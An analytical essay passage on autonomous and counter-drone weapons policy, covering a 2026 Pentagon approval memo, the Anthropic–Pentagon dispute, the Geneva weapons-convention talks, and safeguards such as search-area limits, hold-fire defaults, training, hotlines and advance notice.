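In a memorandum of 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials who approve counter-drone systems to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Unidentified drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and commanders had waited months for some permissions.

A Pentagon press release, published by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, sets out the new procedure. An official who denies a request must give reasons in writing. If an official takes more than 30 days, the requesting unit notifies Hegseth's office. Lawyers should generally finish their reviews within 10 days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon, in the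 same configuration and for the same use, unless a significant change creates a new risk.

All this concerns approval to field a system. According to the release, the memorandum doesn't change existing rules for using counter-drone systems in operations, so it doesn't give crews any new permission to fire. Many of these systems jam a drone's radio instead of shooting it down, so not all of them are autonomous weapons.

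*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth told officials, in a corrected version of the guidance dated 5 November, to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction concerned which lawyers handle the reviews.

Officials can reasonably consider the harm that could come from leaving a base undefended, which is H in the formula for the firing threshold. But they consider W, the harm from shooting at the wrong thing, in the safety review, which they now have less time to do. A gun that passed its tests in an empty desert would face very different air traffic beside a city airport. If officials classify both as the same use, defending a base, they could approve the gun for the airport site based on tests that reveal little about how it would perform there.

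### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, over fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

If the technology became good enough, Anthropic's argument about reliability would no longer apply, but its argument about the final decision still would. Evidence that models can be confident and wrong in new conditions supports the reliability argument. Most of that evidence is about software that classifies images and radar signals, though language models have also given inconsistent answers in wargames.

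The government's side of the dispute is mainly about authority. Trump sets out this position most fully in his June memorandum, which *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links directly to the dispute. Soldiers may depend on an AI system in combat, and a supplier that could switch it off would have power over an operation without being in the chain of command. The memorandum therefore directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or significantly alter such a system without the government's approval.

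Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is somewhat narrower, because it covers only repeated conduct.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A supplier may know best where its model fails, but an army may still have good reason not to let that supplier decide what happens in a battle. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. If so, the argument was mainly about what the Pentagon might want to do later.

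In June, NDTV still described Anthropic as a supplier to the Pentagon's classified networks. Trump's memorandum strengthens the government's position in future contracts, but it leaves reliability to testing. It also directs agencies to buy models from several companies, so one company's refusal may delay a weapon only until another agrees to supply it.

### Negotiations in Geneva

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that directly target people, and restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would cover a drone that searches for soldiers to attack, however accurate it was. Automatic guns that shoot down missiles could remain in service with restrictions.

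A ban on targeting people would not have covered the Patriot systems used in 2003, which were designed to shoot at missiles and aircraft. It might also not cover a drone that searches for fuel tanks, even if people are standing next to the tanks. The ban on unpredictable weapons could cover more weapons, but negotiators would have to agree how predictable a weapon must be and how a state could prove it.

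The United States and Russia have long argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient, because they forbid attacks on civilians and require precautions whatever the weapon. The United States has also argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise, so a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths. But the law doesn't specify how certain a target identification must be before a machine fires, or how much testing the machine needs. Both governments also have an interest in the outcome, because they are developing these weapons and, as WFTV reports, want fewer restrictions on doing so.

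In November 2026, member countries of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a five-day review conference in Geneva. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument". Anews reports that the group will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

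Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the experts now have a deadline for producing a text, but the conference postponed the question that most divides its members.

The convention makes decisions by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a binding agreement in 2028 as well. In a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, 163 states had supported a call for treaty negotiations in October. Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and a similar one on autonomous weapons might leave out the countries most likely to use them.

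### Limits on area, time and target type

A military can adopt safeguards without waiting for a treaty. The simplest is to limit where a weapon may search, which reduces the number of harmless objects it can mistake for a target.

Suppose a loitering munition is looking for a rocket launcher and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for one. If it searches 40 square kilometres and passes 20 trucks, the chance that it attacks a truck is up to about 18%. If the commander restricts it to 4 of those square kilometres, with two trucks, the chance falls to about 2%. But the munition may then miss the launcher, and how likely that is depends on how much the commander knows about the launcher's location. If the launcher is equally likely to be anywhere in the larger area, the restricted munition will miss it nine times out of ten. If scouts are 80% sure that it is in the smaller area, the chance of missing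 it is only one in five.

Time limits are meant to keep a weapon from acting on information that has gone out of date, such as what is on a road or who holds a truck. If the limit is short, the munition sometimes runs out of time just before the target appears. This wastes an expensive weapon or, if the munition cannot land, requires a safe place for it to crash.

Limits on target type help when a weapon's criteria are too broad. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown provides some evidence for such limits, since it judged that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much narrower. But if the enemy had a missile nobody knew about, a battery with narrower criteria would ignore it.

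### Holding fire by default

A weapon that holds fire unless someone releases it gives people a chance to take a second look before it shoots, which a simple firing rule does not. It also protects against mistaken shots when the radio link is lost or nobody has updated the settings.

The Patriot standby rule of 2003 failed because Patriot's computer stayed in automatic mode. A stricter rule then required the Air Force to approve each shot, and there were no more mistaken shots. But Iraq launched nothing else that Patriot needed to stop, so it is unknown how many people the stricter rule might have left undefended.

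Holding fire carries little risk when a weapon has nobody to protect, but it is dangerous for a gun that is a ship's last defence. An enemy who knows that the gun needs a signal before it can fire will try to jam that signal. Designers could therefore make holding fire the default for weapons that search for targets, and let crews switch close defences to automatic only when they expect an attack.

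### Training

Training is meant to stop operators from trusting a weapon in conditions where it tends to fail. Directive 3000.09 requires the services to certify that operators understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, including under enemy countermeasures.

The evidence on whether such training works is mixed. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians, though their education may not be the reason. Patriot crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes in tests after the Army's reforms, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

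A longer career in one specialism might help with that. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon planned to give the services direction on robotics career fields by 4 December 2026. The Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating by October 2027. Specialists cost money and leave fewer people for other work. Crews who learn to doubt a machine will sometimes hesitate when it is right, so exercises need to include real threats as well as false alarms. Even the best crew will miss an error if the faulty display is its only source of information.

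### Hotlines and advance notice

Hotlines are meant for the time after a mistaken shot, when the victim has to decide whether it was an attack. India took two days to explain its stray missile in 2022. A direct line between military headquarters could shorten that to minutes, if the state that fired knows what happened and someone has the authority to admit it.

A call telling the enemy that a shot was a mistake is more convincing if the caller also switches off similar weapons and offers to share the weapons' records. Both steps are militarily risky, because the enemy could attack during the pause or learn how the weapon works. The call also has to come before any automatic return fire.

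The closest precedent is a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on incidents at sea. The two navies agreed on signals, warnings of dangerous exercises, and regular meetings to discuss encounters that had gone wrong. Many naval officers credited the agreement with reducing dangerous manoeuvres, although relations between the two countries were also improving at the time. The agreement regulated captains who could see each other and follow a shared code, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

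Advance notice can prevent mistaken shots. A state could announce when an automatic air-defence zone will be active, so that harmless aircraft stay away. With fewer harmless aircraft in the zone, a larger share of the weapon's alarms would be correct. In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, 10 of them hostile, only one alarm in three was correct. If a warning kept away 90% of the harmless aircraft, the same classifier would raise about 10 correct alarms and two false ones, so about five in six would be correct.

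Closing Iran's airspace for a few hours in January 2020 would almost certainly have saved everyone on board Flight 752. But it would also have grounded flights and signalled to the United States that Iran expected an attack. A public warning can also reveal where an air-defence battery is.

Notice works only if it reaches the people who need it. In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile attack. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the message on to the operators. An airliner's pilots may miss a warning in the same way, and a weapons crew that believes everyone has received it may then be more willing to fire at their plane.
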